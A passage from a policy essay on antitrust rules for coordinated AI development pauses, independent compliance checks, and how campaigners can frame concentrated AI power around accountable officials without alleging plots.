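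Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The proposal would amend a 1993 law that protects some joint research but not agreements to restrict output. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to sue over a proposed arrangement, but the letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies were planning an industry standards body, to which this warning applies.

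Mondaq advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, limit the exchange of sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. That would protect customers but do little about political power. Checks that reveal a rival's training runs would give ambitious developers a quick way to notice cheating, which they usually lack when they try to hold back together. An independent body could reduce this risk by doing the checking itself and telling developers only whether each of them had complied. It could also publish the minutes of their meetings and refuse to discuss lobbying or government contracts. A legal requirement would remove the need for an agreement, but the government would then decide who had to stop, which again risks strengthening a president.

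### How to describe the danger

People may be more willing to act when they can name someone responsible. For *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson listened to small groups of working people discussing public issues. He argued that anger about an injustice needs a human target, and that people who attribute suffering to abstract forces are more likely to accept it. He also warned that angry people can pick the wrong target.

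Talk of plots can also discourage people from taking part in politics. Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas (2014) found that people who read material supporting conspiracy theories about government were less willing to take part than people who read material refuting them, partly because they felt powerless. Accusing everyone in the industry of conspiracy could also drive away people whose help matters, such as an engineer who might report a hidden loyalty or an officer who might refuse an order. If an investigation found no plot, the public might wrongly conclude that there was no danger.

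Explaining an outcome by social structures can direct attention to someone able to act, such as the government, without making the outcome seem inevitable. In experiments reported in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Shanto Iyengar showed people television news about poverty. Those who saw stories about individual poor people tended to hold the poor responsible, while those who saw reports on general conditions more often held society and the government responsible.

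None of these studies concerned AI, and a short experiment can't show whether a coalition will last for years. Still, campaigners can give people a target without alleging a plot. They could say which minister is about to make the army dependent on one supplier, when the contract comes up for renewal, and which legislators could refuse to fund it.
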